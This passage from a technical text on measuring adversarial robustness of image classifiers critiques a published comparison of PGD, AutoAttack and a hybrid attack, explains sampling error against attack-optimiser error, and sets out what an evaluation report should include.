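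The comparison with gradient-based attacks is less convincing. On an adversarially trained network, Kim and colleagues report that their hybrid attack broke 40.5% of the 8,703 correctly classified images, compared with 40.3% for AutoAttack and 39.6% for PGD. The gain over AutoAttack is about 17 images. Croce and Hein had already measured 49.25% accuracy under AutoAttack for what appears to be the same network at the same ε. By that measurement, AutoAttack broke 43.4% of the correctly classified images, more than the hybrid did. AutoAttack's result in the newer study is close to what Auto-PGD with cross-entropy achieves alone, so some of AutoAttack's component attacks may not have run properly.

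Kim and colleagues also tested a classifier that rounds every colour value to the nearest fifth, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Their attack fooled it on 53.8% of the images, PGD on 13.5% and AutoAttack on 0.0%. AutoAttack's 0.0% is hard to believe, because it includes the Square Attack, which needs no gradients. If colour values are spread evenly, a change of 8/255 can push about 31% of them over a rounding threshold, so even random patterns should fool the model on some images. The new attack's advantage over plain PGD is plausible, but a fair test would have included BPDA, the standard way to approximate gradients through rounding.

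### Sampling error and optimiser error

A test set is a sample of the images that the model might meet, so a robust accuracy p measured on N images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{N}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images and 0.5 for 10,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the 50.5% in the example has an interval of roughly 47.4% to 53.6%.

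The interval describes how the same attacks would do on other images of the same kind. It doesn't account for vulnerable images that the attacks missed. These misses always make measured robust accuracy too high, and testing more images doesn't reduce the error. If the attacks miss vulnerable images that make up 5% of all images, measured robust accuracy will on average be 5 percentage points too high, whether the test uses 1,000 images or 10,000. The larger test gives a narrower interval, but it is still centred on average on the same wrong value.

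The larger MeanSparse network's leaderboard accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 points, but Auto-PGD with BPDA lowered that accuracy by 2.2 points. The first-placed network leads it by 0.61 points. If the two networks had been tested on separate sets of 10,000 images, that lead would be about one standard error of the difference. They were tested on the same images, which makes the comparison more precise, but an attack that lowered one of the figures by another point could still reverse the order.

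When two attacks are run on the same images, a difference much smaller than 1.6 points can still be real. In the example, the Square Attack found 15 failures that PGD missed. Those 15 failures are certain, and the only uncertainty is how often such failures occur on other images. The estimated rate is 1.5%, with a standard error of about 0.4 points.

With limited computation, it can be better to attack fewer images more thoroughly. Suppose a longer attack takes ten times as much computation per image as a shorter one and lowers accuracy by three more points. Running the longer attack on 1,000 images gives a standard error of 1.6 points. Running the shorter one on 10,000 images reduces the standard error to 0.5 points but leaves the measured accuracy at least three points too high.

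### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the attacks and judge how hard the evaluator searched. For the 1,000-image example, a report could contain the following entries.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat model | l-infinity, ε = 8/255, any wrong class, full access to the model |
| Images | The first 1,000 test images, with accuracy before the attack |
| PGD | Margin loss, 100 steps of 2/255, 5 random restarts, best point kept |
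| Square Attack | Margin loss, 5,000 queries, 1 run |
| Adaptive attack | Which parts of the defence it targets, or why the model needs none |
| Software | Library and version, with its result on a public model |
| Random seeds | The seed for each run, and how much results vary between seeds |
| Result of each attack | 52.0% under PGD, 54.0% under the Square Attack |
| Overlap | 3.5% broken only by PGD, 1.5% only by the Square Attack |
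| Combined result | At most 50.5% on these images, standard error 1.6 points |
| Diagnostic tests | Accuracy at larger ε, with more steps and with another loss |

The separate results matter because the combined figure doesn't show how well each attack did. The combined figure could also be 50.5% if PGD had failed on 90% of the images and the Square Attack had found nearly all the adversarial examples, which would be a strong sign of gradient masking. If each attack runs only on the images that the previous attacks failed on, as in AutoAttack, the evaluator has to run the later attacks again on all the images to get their separate results.

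It also helps to publish the adversarial examples, stored precisely enough that rounding does not make them fail. A later evaluator can then devote nearly all their computation to the 505 images that no attack has yet succeeded on.
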